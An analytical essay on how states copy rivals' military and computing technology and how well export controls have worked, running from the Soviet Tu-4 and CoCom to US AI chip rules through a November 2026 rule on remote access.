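The Soviet Union also needed an aircraft to carry the bomb. During the war it asked the United States for 120 B-29s, the most advanced heavy bombers of the time, but did not get them. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed. The Soviet Union, which was not yet at war with Japan, kept the aircraft. According to *Carbon Copy Bomber* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009), Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev in June 1945 to copy the B-29 within two years.

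Tupolev's engineers dismantled one aircraft, kept a second for reference and flew the third. They measured, photographed and weighed every part and identified its materials. The work required about 105,000 drawings and involved some 900 factories and research institutes. Stalin wanted an exact copy, partly because a change to one part could force changes to others. The engineers reportedly needed a general's permission even to use Soviet parachutes. Tupolev had good reason to obey, because he had already spent years as a prisoner on absurd charges of treason.

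Even so, Soviet engineers could not copy Boeing's bomber exactly. American manufacturers specified aluminium sheet in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled it in metric thicknesses. Using the next thickness up throughout would have made the bomber too heavy, and using the next one down might have caused parts to fail. The engineers had to work out the strength each part needed, which meant redoing some of Boeing's design work. The finished aircraft weighed less than one percent more than the original.

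The Soviet Union had bought licences to build American Wright engines, and after years of building them its factories could supply a suitable engine of their own instead of copying the B-29's. They had no experience with the system of analogue computers that aimed the bomber's guns by remote control, and it was among the hardest parts to copy.

The Tu-4 first flew in May 1947, and the Soviet Union eventually built 847. In 1951 one dropped the first Soviet atomic bomb released from an aircraft. But when the Tu-4 entered service in large numbers in 1949, the bomber it copied was five years old, and the United States was already testing the B-47, a much faster jet. The more lasting gain was that Soviet factories had learned to make new alloys, plastics and electronics. The Soviet Union had its own jet bomber in service by 1954.

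### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that such feats have become much less likely. They accept that a modern rival can steal more data than any spy in the 1940s could carry, but they think weapons have grown so complex that they are now harder to copy overall. To use stolen designs, a state needs what they call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and accumulated experience to understand and reproduce a foreign technology.

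In the early twentieth century, much of this capacity could come from civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, a car maker, entered the aircraft engine business during the First World War and was delivering a reliable engine within a year. Advanced weapons now require much more specialised skills. Few car factories would ever need to notice a screw head sticking out by less than an eighth of an inch, but three of them can ruin a stealth aircraft's ability to evade radar.

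More of the knowledge is also tacit, and even the country that developed a technology can lose it. The United States made a classified material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s. When it needed more, it had few records of the process, and most of the experts had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million. A rival working from stolen drawings would probably struggle more than the United States did.

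Gilli and Gilli's main evidence compares two rising powers. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building modern warships when Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906. Its naval chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on turbines, and German yards had worked on outdated designs until late 1905 despite knowing about the all-big-gun idea since 1903. Germany still matched the British ships within three to five years. By 1911 German firms without foreign partners were making modern turbines. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, by Gilli and Gilli's figures, 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45 percent of British ones.

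China had far more help with its J-20 stealth fighter. Hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers between 2007 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, and its aerospace firms worked with most of the leading Western engine makers. Yet Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 that entered service in 2017 clearly inferior to the American F-22. They pointed to small forewings that made it easier to detect from the front, and to reported trouble with the flight software. The worst problem was the engine. China had spent about $22 billion on developing a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, but the one intended for the J-20 still was not ready, and one had exploded in a ground test.

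Gilli and Gilli also argue that imitation saved China little time or money. The F-22 and the J-20 each took about twenty years from the start of the project to service. This comparison understates China's progress, because its industry began with experience mainly of Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s, while American firms had already built modern fighters and stealth aircraft. They put the cost saving at 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they quote, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent.

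### Objections, and China's newer aircraft

In *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth*, published in The Diplomat, the political scientist Robert Farley questions whether the *Dreadnought* and the stealth fighter are comparable. The *Dreadnought* combined technologies that already existed, whereas stealth needed new research. Japan and the United States had thought of an all-big-gun ship before Britain finished one, but they built theirs more slowly. Farley suggests precision-guided weapons as a better modern comparison, since they also combine existing parts, and China seems to have mastered them more easily than stealth. Many industrial countries can also build cruise and ballistic missiles. If he is right, the contrast between the battleship and the fighter is due as much to the choice of weapons as to the century between them.

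Farley adds that the article has little on export controls, patents and the arms trade. Some of China's difficulty may have come from laws that kept it from buying what it needed. Legitimate joint production may also spread military technology better than hacking does.

In their reply, The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology*, Gilli and Gilli stress how little stealth had spread despite decades of published theory and a captured aircraft. They grant that China was ahead of every country except the United States, but think second place may be worth little when stealth aircraft have to evade radar. A small flaw can make an aircraft detectable, so the last improvements are the most expensive and the most important. That is a good reason to expect slow progress at the frontier, but it doesn't answer Farley's point that many weapons are useful without being the best.

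The record since then is mixed. In December 2025, according to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon still expected China's engines to improve gradually. But China has switched the J-20 from Russian engines to improved Chinese ones and is building the aircraft in large numbers. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research centre, projects that about 1,000 will be in service by 2030, according to Defence Security Asia's *China on Track to Deploy 1,000 J-20 Stealth Fighters by 2030*. The United States built fewer than 200 F-22s before ending production, although it has many more of the newer F-35.

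China is also flying two more advanced prototypes, which outside observers call the J-36 and J-50. RUSI judges that both are "clearly designed" for stealth against a broad range of radars (quoted in EurAsian Times, 2026). No aircraft in American service looks like the three-engined J-36, so China is no longer only imitating. How well the two aircraft hide from radar is secret, and Gilli and Gilli (2018) warned that an aircraft's shape reveals little about its sensors and software.

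Gilli and Gilli's account of why the J-20 was slow and expensive to develop still looks sound. Their expectation that the American lead would be hard to erode looks weaker, because a country's engineers carry their experience from one difficult project to the next. They claimed only that China could not catch up cheaply or quickly, not that it was bound to fail.

### Money and organisation as separate barriers

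Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh also challenged Gilli and Gilli in the journal that had published the original article. *Correspondence* (2019) prints their letters and Gilli and Gilli's reply. Horowitz had written earlier that specific technologies are not difficult to copy. In his adoption-capacity theory, the main obstacle for a military is paying for an innovation and reorganising itself to use it.

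In Horowitz's theory, a rival faces two separate barriers to copying a technology. The financial barrier depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational barrier depends on how much an armed force has to change its training, careers and habits. Horowitz expects these changes to be harder for organisations that are older, spend little on experiments or define their purpose narrowly. For example, a navy that believes its job is to win battles between battleships will resist the aircraft carrier more than one that believes its job is to control the sea.

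Nuclear weapons illustrate the financial barrier because they are expensive but make only modest demands on organisation. The American wartime project cost about $2 billion. Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little, but a group has to recruit people who will die and win support for the tactic. Horowitz found that older militant groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while many younger groups did.

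Gilli and Gilli dispute this case as well. They argue that groups turn to suicide bombing when their targets are hard to attack in any other way, so a group that never adopted it may not have needed it. In an exchange published by H-Diplo/ISSF, they and Horowitz also disagree over whether an organisation's size is a fair test of his theory. Horowitz replied that he had no theoretical reason to expect size to matter for suicide bombing. The dispute shows that the theory is hard to test, because an outsider can rarely tell whether an organisation was unable to change or saw no reason to.

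### Using a technology widely

Jeffrey Ding looks at whole economies rather than armies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he argues that a state's ability to spread a general-purpose technology through many industries matters more than who makes the breakthroughs, which gets too much attention in discussions of Chinese AI. This ability, which he calls diffusion capacity, depends heavily on having enough ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt the technology to local needs.

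Ding argues that a country that invents little can still do well if its firms are good at adopting what others invent. One of his examples is the United States around 1900. Germany led in much of the period's science, especially chemistry, but the United States trained many mechanical engineers and spread new machine tools across its factories.

Ding found that China had an implementation gap in AI, citing its limited adoption of earlier information technologies, regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. The evidence from earlier technologies is indirect, because a country that was slow to adopt one kind of software may adopt the next faster. His argument also matters less when a few users can do great damage. For example, a military unit can use one powerful model in a cyberattack even if the wider economy is short of AI engineers.

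### What makes copying fast or slow

A state's existing industry probably best predicts how fast it can copy a technology. Germany was already building battleships before it copied a newer foreign design, and Soviet factories were already building engines descended from American ones. A state that lacks the underlying skills has to acquire them first, which can take longer than the copying itself. A rival's second project in a field therefore usually predicts its future speed better than its first, which may include the time spent acquiring those skills.

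Copying also goes faster when a mediocre copy is good enough. An atomic bomb with half the intended power can still destroy a city, but a stealth fighter that is easier to detect than intended may be shot down before it can fire. Missiles are usually more like the bomb, because a state can make up for poor accuracy by firing more of them.

A technology is also harder to copy when its parts depend on one another. If the parts work largely independently, a copier can buy some, substitute others and fix one problem at a time, as the Soviet Union did with the Tu-4's engine. In a modern fighter, a change to the shape can require new flight software, and a weaker engine can limit the fuel or weapons the aircraft carries. The Chinese J-15, a carrier fighter copied from a Russian design, could take off from a carrier's ramp only with half its fuel or half its missiles.

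A leader that improves its product quickly makes each copy less valuable. The Soviet Tu-4 was an excellent copy of the American B-29, but the B-29 was already ageing. Atomic bombs became outdated more slowly, so a copy of the 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949.

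## How states withhold technology, and how well it has worked

A state copying a rival's technology has to make whatever it cannot buy or steal, so the leading state can slow it down by withholding the inputs it is least able to make. The leader has to find a choke point, bring every supplier into the policy, stop buyers from reselling to the rival, and keep the list of restricted goods up to date. Failing at any one of these can make the others useless.

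### Finding and closing a choke point

A leading state can mistake an input for a choke point because it is hard to judge from outside whether a rival has a substitute. Most nuclear reactors need either enriched uranium or heavy water, a rare form of water that few countries produce, so suppliers who refuse to sell both can stop many reactor projects. North Korea asked East Germany, Czechoslovakia, the Soviet Union and China for nuclear help for years without success. According to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (2018), it then chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water. Britain had used a similar design in the 1950s, but the reactor, complete by the mid-1980s, could still make plutonium for weapons.

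A state can withhold a technology alone while it has a monopoly, but most monopolies end. During the Cold War the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which began work in January 1950 with seven members and had 15 by 1953. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as having no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions. American aid held it together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Neutral Sweden and Switzerland could supply some of the goods on CoCom's lists but never joined, though they cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

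Even when every supplier agrees to withhold a technology, a friendly buyer can pass it on. In 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of an American VAX computer system that a West German dealer had bought through a South African front company and was sending towards the Soviet Union. In the sale of Japanese milling machines for making Soviet submarine propellers, the manufacturer itself broke the rules.

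Policing resale also burdens honest traders and can drive customers to suppliers whom the leader does not control. *Export Controls*, a critique of the American system, put the share of US industrial exports that needed a licence at about 40 percent. *U.S. Shift Urged On Export Rules For Technology*, a news report from December 1988, reported that European executives complained about the paperwork required to resell American components, even to American allies. Some manufacturers had switched to Japanese parts to avoid it.

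Control lists go out of date quickly in a field like computing, where cheap machines soon match the power of expensive ones. CoCom completed seven reviews of its lists between 1954 and 1975, roughly one every three or four years. The computer panel for the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) concluded that many computer products had become impossible to control in practice. Trying to control them anyway hurt American firms, wasted officials' time and made the system less credible. A Stanford University study of export thresholds for high-performance computers looked for a lower bound based on the machines that other countries could build and those too common to control. A threshold below that bound denies the rival nothing, and a higher one is useful only if important military work needs more computing power than the rival can already get.

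### CoCom and the Soviet computer

CoCom had separate lists for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods with possible military uses. Computers were on the industrial list. Members agreed not to sell some goods on that list at all, to sell others only in limited quantities, and to sell the rest only if they monitored how the buyer used them. By one estimate, the number of embargoed items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War, and had fallen to 149 by 1976.

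Members could also ask for one-off exceptions, which required unanimous approval. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. The United States wanted the strictest embargo but made about half of the requests, probably because its firms sold so many of the best computers. It let Britain sell slower computers to the Soviet bloc to keep Britain committed to the controls on fast ones, according to the Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War*. By the 1970s, the Soviet bloc could buy Western computers, but usually not the best ones.

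The Soviet Union started close behind the leaders in computing. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) dates its first stored-program computer to 1951, two years after Britain's. By the mid-1960s the United States was far ahead. IBM made more than 14,000 computers of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963, whereas Soviet factories took about 15 years to make perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its successor.

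In 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to rely on foreign computer technology instead of paying for so much research at home. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, notes that the decision came within months of a loosening of American controls, which allowed licences for production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. By 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies had settled on copying the IBM System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. They called their version the Unified System, or Ryad. IBM's design was already proven, and a successful copy could run the huge stock of software that IBM and its customers had written.

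The Soviet bloc used nearly every means of collecting information, open and secret, according to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980). Technical documents, some public and some proprietary, helped the Ryad's designers more than IBM machines did. Soviet organisations that had bought IBM computers legally could also take part in SHARE, the user group in which IBM's customers exchanged programs. An embargo on hardware did little to stop the bloc from collecting such information.

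But the designers still had to make the parts. They tried to copy a set of Texas Instruments circuits exactly, ran into production problems and had to add a transistor to reach similar speeds. IBM's lowest-level control programs were practically useless to them because the Soviet components ran at different speeds. One large model, the ES-1050, had 12-layer circuit boards, while American designers typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits. The CIA suspected that Soviet engineers had read the enthusiastic Western articles about multilayer boards but missed the later disappointment with them. Western experts thought the Soviet bloc took about as long to adapt IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them.

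The CIA put the Soviet bloc about seven years behind the West in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. Time reported expert estimates of a three-to-ten-year gap in the late 1970s. In 1988 a US National Research Council committee led by Goodman estimated a gap of five to ten years for many computer technologies. These figures don't show whether the gap grew, because the CIA forecast which computers would be in use, while the committee estimated the lag in the technology.

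### Central planning or export controls?

Much of the Soviet lag in computing would have existed without CoCom. In the 1950s American salesmen were selling cash registers and punched-card machines to thousands of businesses, which later bought computers. The Soviet Union had no such industry and little demand for data processing. Goodman thinks the Soviet military could have had more powerful transistor computers before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The Soviet government also limited the spread of foreign technology inside the country and restricted its specialists' travel, which kept them from learning through personal contact.

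Soviet organisations often made little use of the Western computers they did get. Time reported that the airline Aeroflot bought two American Univac computers in 1975, for about $5 million each, to handle international reservations, but had still not computerised its domestic ones. *Selling the Russians the Rope?* finds that most Soviet technology imports went to fields in which the Soviet Union lagged, and that it absorbed them poorly for the same political and economic reasons that had caused the lag.

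East Germany complicates the argument, because it also had central planning and faced CoCom controls, yet built better computers. Its ES-1040 could run an unmodified IBM operating system, and the CIA judged the quality of its circuit boards close to Western standards. The CIA credited East German engineering skill and access to Western technology, particularly in West Germany. Good computers were therefore possible under central planning, and leaks in the controls probably helped East Germany build them.

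The controls mattered most for things that documents could not replace, such as very fast computers and equipment for making chips. Goodman's 1988 committee thought certain Western technologies would help Soviet production enormously if the Soviet Union could get them. No one knows how long the controls delayed the Soviet Union. The National Academies acknowledged in 1987 that even the evidence on illegal acquisition was fragmentary, since the cases investigators uncovered might not have been typical. I think central planning caused most of the lag, and the controls made it harder for the Soviet Union to catch up by buying Western technology.

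Cappiello gives the controls more weight and argues that policies on both sides widened the gap. In her account, relaxing the controls did as much harm to Soviet computing as enforcing them, because it tempted the government to abandon original research. A former Soviet deputy minister, Mikhail Sulim, said that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one". But her evidence that the relaxed controls caused this decision is mostly its timing, and research costs were already pushing the Soviet government toward it.

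### Encryption had no choke point

In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, the mathematics that scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government classed encryption as a munition. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, while American companies lobbied against rules that hurt their sales. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls.

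Export rules on encryption were hard to enforce because software can be printed as text. Exporting the encryption program PGP on a disk required a licence, but exporting its source code in a printed book did not. PGP's supporters printed the code, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

Companies could export weaker products more easily, so a web browser might use a 128-bit key at home and a 40-bit key abroad. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a French researcher found the right one in eight days by trying possible keys on borrowed computers. A foreign government that wanted strong encryption could hire mathematicians or download a program, so mostly ordinary customers were left with weak keys. The controls may have delayed the everyday use of strong encryption, which would have made some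 spying easier. They also left weak options in widely used software, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still exploit them.

### Nuclear supplies, the treaty and sanctions

Nuclear supply controls have a better record, partly because governments combined them with other policies. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire the weapons, and in return they can obtain civilian nuclear technology. In 1974 India tested a bomb with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules.

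The Soviet Union took part in efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, a major difference from CoCom. The United States and the Soviet Union opposed each other almost everywhere, but neither wanted many more nuclear powers. Bell (2023) counts this cooperation among the successes of American policy, along with sanctions and the leverage from supplying civilian nuclear energy programmes. The United States also promised to defend some allies, which gave them less reason to build a bomb because they could lose that protection if they tried.

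Sanctions look ineffective if one counts only the cases in which a government imposed them, because states that fear sanctions may never start a weapons programme, and those that start one anyway have usually decided they can withstand them. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) tests this explanation with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Miller compares countries by how much they depended on the United States for trade and security, and looks for a change after the late 1970s, when new American laws made the threat of sanctions credible. He also compiled a data set of American nuclear sanctions and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

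Miller finds that the threat of sanctions deterred states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but that sanctions did not stop programmes already under way in the isolated states that ignored the threat. According to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of his work, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple more had done so by the time the profile was published. The count alone cannot show what caused this large fall. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, the thesis behind this research, adds that a credible threat can also stop an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

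Reviewers in an ISSF roundtable generally judged Miller's later book on the subject a strong contribution. The main difficulty is that the supplier states also tightened their rules in the 1970s, and more countries joined the treaty in the same period. Many of the states that depended most on the United States also had its military protection. A regression can adjust for some of this, but the fear of sanctions is hard to separate from the wish to keep an ally.

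Supplying civilian nuclear technology can help controls work, even though it teaches skills that are useful for building weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a country with nuclear power stations attracts more scrutiny, so outsiders are more likely to notice a secret weapons programme. It also has more to lose if suppliers cut it off. Suppliers that sell reactors on conditions can therefore threaten to stop supplying, which they could not do if they had refused to sell.

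The treaty's own contribution is uncertain. A memo for the Stanton Foundation (2016) reports that the treaty is irrelevant or marginal in most of the scholarly accounts it surveys. Supply controls have also had serious gaps. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan used designs and supplier lists from a European enrichment company to help build Pakistan's bomb, and later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Sanctions are also less effective when the target doubts that giving up its programme will end them. CNAS (2019) cites Iraq, which stayed under crippling sanctions after dismantling its weapons programmes.

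These differences explain much of why the three efforts turned out as they did. Encryption was easy to copy and had millions of legitimate users. Computers were harder to make, but their documentation circulated widely, and the Soviet Union had little reason to go without them. Bomb material is hard to produce, few states could supply the equipment, and many of the countries that wanted it depended on the United States for trade or protection. The Soviet Union, however, had the bomb before the treaty, the suppliers' group or the sanctions laws existed, so the nuclear record is better evidence that a leader can restrain its allies and clients than that it can hold back a rival great power.

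### When a leader would rather share

A leading country can also lose by withholding technology, because a poorer rival has less to trade or less to seize in a conflict. Economists have studied this choice with a model of two countries that divide their resources between "guns" (arms) and "butter" (everything people consume). *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest version.

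The two countries have the same amount of labour, but the leader's technology makes its labour more productive. First, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept. Then each chooses how many guns to make. With some fixed probability there is peace, and each country consumes its own butter. Otherwise there is a conflict, and they divide all the butter in proportion to their guns. If σ is the probability of peace, a country's expected payoff is:

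σ × (its own butter) + (1 − σ) × (its share of all guns) × (all butter)

When the technology is useful for both guns and butter, improving the laggard's technology lets it make more butter, some of which the leader may win in a conflict, but also more guns. If the laggard's productivity is below (1 − σ)/(3 + σ) of the leader's, where σ is the chance of peace, it makes only guns and puts any improvement into more guns, which is bad for the leader. This threshold is one third when conflict is certain and one seventh when the chance of peace is 50 percent.

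A worked example shows when the leader refuses to share its technology. Suppose conflict is certain and the leader can make 12 units of guns and butter in total. If the laggard can make only one unit, it makes one gun. The leader's best choice is then to make about 2.6 guns and 9.4 units of butter, of which it keeps about 6.8. If it shares its technology and the laggard can use it fully, each country makes six guns and six units of butter, and the leader ends up with six units of butter, so it does better by refusing. But if the laggard can make two units without the technology, the leader gets only about 5.4 units of butter by refusing and still gets six by sharing. In this example, the leader does better by refusing only if the laggard has less than one eighth of its productivity.

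Laggards below that line are in what Camacho and colleagues call a "low-technology trap". They stay behind because the leader will not help countries that are so far behind. More countries fall into the trap when laggards are bad at absorbing new technology. In the example, if the laggard could reach only half the leader's productivity after a transfer, the leader would refuse any laggard that started below about 3.1 units. Fewer countries fall into the trap when peace is more likely.

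Sometimes the laggard, not the leader, refuses a transfer. *Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2022), which presents an earlier version of the model, also considers technology that helps only with making butter. A laggard that receives it has more reason to make butter and makes fewer guns. The leader then has a larger prize to fight for and makes more guns. If the gap between them is large and peace is fairly unlikely, though not impossible, the laggard can end up worse off, in which case it will turn the technology down.

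The model leaves out much of what makes denial difficult. It has no third country that could sell the technology instead, and the laggard cannot steal or invent it. The model also assumes that the leader cares only about how much butter it has. A government that also cared about staying ahead of its rival would withhold the technology more often.

Camacho and colleagues test the 2025 version, measuring technology transfer by the patents that inventors from one country took out in another between 1995 and 2018, and the risk of conflict by sanctions. Countries in the top half of the world's patent distribution count as leaders and the rest as laggards. The sample has 62,176 observations. The regression controls for anything specific to the sending or receiving country in a given year, and for permanent features of each pair of countries.

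Sanctions by themselves had no clear effect. The estimate implies about 3 percent fewer patents, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When there were sanctions between a leader and a laggard, transfers were lower if the gap between them was wider and higher if the laggard was more capable, as the model predicts. Doubling the gap is associated with about 6 percent fewer patents (coefficient −0.096), and doubling the laggard's capacity, measured by its number of patents, with about 17 percent more (coefficient 0.232), if the other stays the same.

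These results give the model only modest support. The effect of capacity was no longer statistically significant in a comparison of only the top and bottom quarters of countries. The effect of the gap was also much smaller, at −0.012, in the regression without capacity. Patents are also a rather indirect measure of the transfers in the model, because companies usually take out foreign patents to protect their sales, patents are public, and governments do not choose which inventions their firms patent abroad.

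### Does denial build up the rival's own industry?

Critics of denial often argue that it forces rivals to build what they used to buy. Satellite navigation is an example. The United States made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards it could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this possibility was enough to make others build alternatives. Europe funded Galileo, Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. National pride and contracts for local industry probably motivated them too. China completed its worldwide service only in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational, so the threat of denial encouraged a competitor but did not produce one quickly.

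Supercomputers provide two more examples. In the late 1980s the United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted and offered a less powerful one for weather forecasting. India set up a national computing centre in 1988 and in 1991 unveiled its own supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, which used British processors. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from supplying chips to upgrade China's Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest supercomputer. A year later a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. China had been developing the Sunway processors for years before the United States blocked Intel's chips, and had used an earlier one in a supercomputer in 2011.

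The Soviet case mostly points the other way. Decades of restrictions did not produce a competitive Soviet computer industry, even though the government had strong reasons to want one and could order factories to build computers. But Cappiello's account of 1967 supports the critics on one point, since easier access to foreign technology helped persuade the Soviet Union to abandon its own designs. Open access also hurt computer makers in other countries. Goodman notes that most industrialised non-communist states had trouble competing with American firms even in their home markets, despite some government protection.

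When a state withholds a technology, its rival's manufacturers gain customers who would otherwise buy better foreign products. The manufacturers can take advantage of this if they have capable engineers, enough money and buyers who demand improvements. The Soviet Union had capable engineers, but its computer factories faced little pressure from customers. A rival with a large commercial electronics industry is more likely to benefit from being cut off, though it may spend years with inferior equipment first.

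## US controls on AI chips and China's response

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep advanced chips, and the machines for making them, from China. China makes more electronics than any other country, and its AI companies would buy far more of these chips than they can get. The United States has a stronger choke point than CoCom had over Soviet computers, but China has more money, more commercial customers and a much better electronics industry than the Soviet Union had.

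### Who makes an AI chip

No country makes an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones, and AMD and Google design others. All three have their chips made by a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. For the best AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

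The hardest input to replace is the machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. Foundries use light to print circuits on silicon, and finer circuits generally need light of a shorter wavelength. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the machine produces it by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. ASML and its suppliers needed roughly two decades to turn early prototypes into machines fit for mass production. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

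Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain chips made anywhere in the world if the maker used American technology, software or equipment, as every advanced foundry does. It therefore needs less agreement from its allies than it did under CoCom, though in 2023 it still had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines.

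Export controls are much easier to enforce on chipmaking machines than on chips. ASML sells a few dozen EUV lithography machines a year, each the size of a bus, and its engineers have to maintain them. Nvidia sells millions of chips, and a smuggler can carry several in a suitcase.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The first rules, in October 2022, required a licence to sell China any chip that was both very powerful and able to exchange data with other chips very quickly. They also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with versions of its chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell to China.

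A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that writes export rules, stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict. It also began to require a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. In December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to the controls.

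In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system with different terms for different groups of countries and controlled the weights of some AI models. American companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

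Policy on direct sales to China changed direction several times. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far better chip. The rules score a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × the number of bits in each number processed

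The H20 scores about 2,400 and the H200 about 15,800.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the conditions for H200 sales in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory speed, officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The seller must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and it may ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely.

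Those safeguards depend on officials checking who the buyer is. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be empty. The firm's owners had links to a fund already on the department's trade blacklist.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies were using large numbers of Nvidia chips they did not own. In August 2026, American officials were working out how Chinese AI firms legally rented these chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had drawn attention to the practice.

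### What the November 2026 rule changed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, has three main parts, the first of which deals with rented compute. The Bureau had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy for a data centre in Shanghai.

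A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to Chinese-owned firms, or to firms from Macau or the other arms-embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. A Chinese firm could stay below the threshold and still run around a dozen copies of Kimi K3 on H200s, using the minimum of 64 chips per copy that the model's developer recommends. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of chips.

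The rule adds up the compute in data centres that work together as one system, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings. An operator also needs a licence to switch chips it bought for a permitted customer to a Chinese customer. Operators that were already serving Chinese firms have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule exempts the systems that shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

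The second part covers physical shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies there could previously buy advanced chips without a licence unless they had a Chinese parent, so a local front company could easily buy chips and resell them to China. American-owned companies remain exempt if the seller reports the transactions, so American cloud firms can keep building there.

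The third part deals with Chinese chip designers who use foreign foundries. One such foundry, TSMC, had already made more than two million pieces of silicon for the Chinese firm Sophgo, and these apparently ended up in AI processors from Huawei, the electronics company that designs China's leading AI chips. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in 2024.

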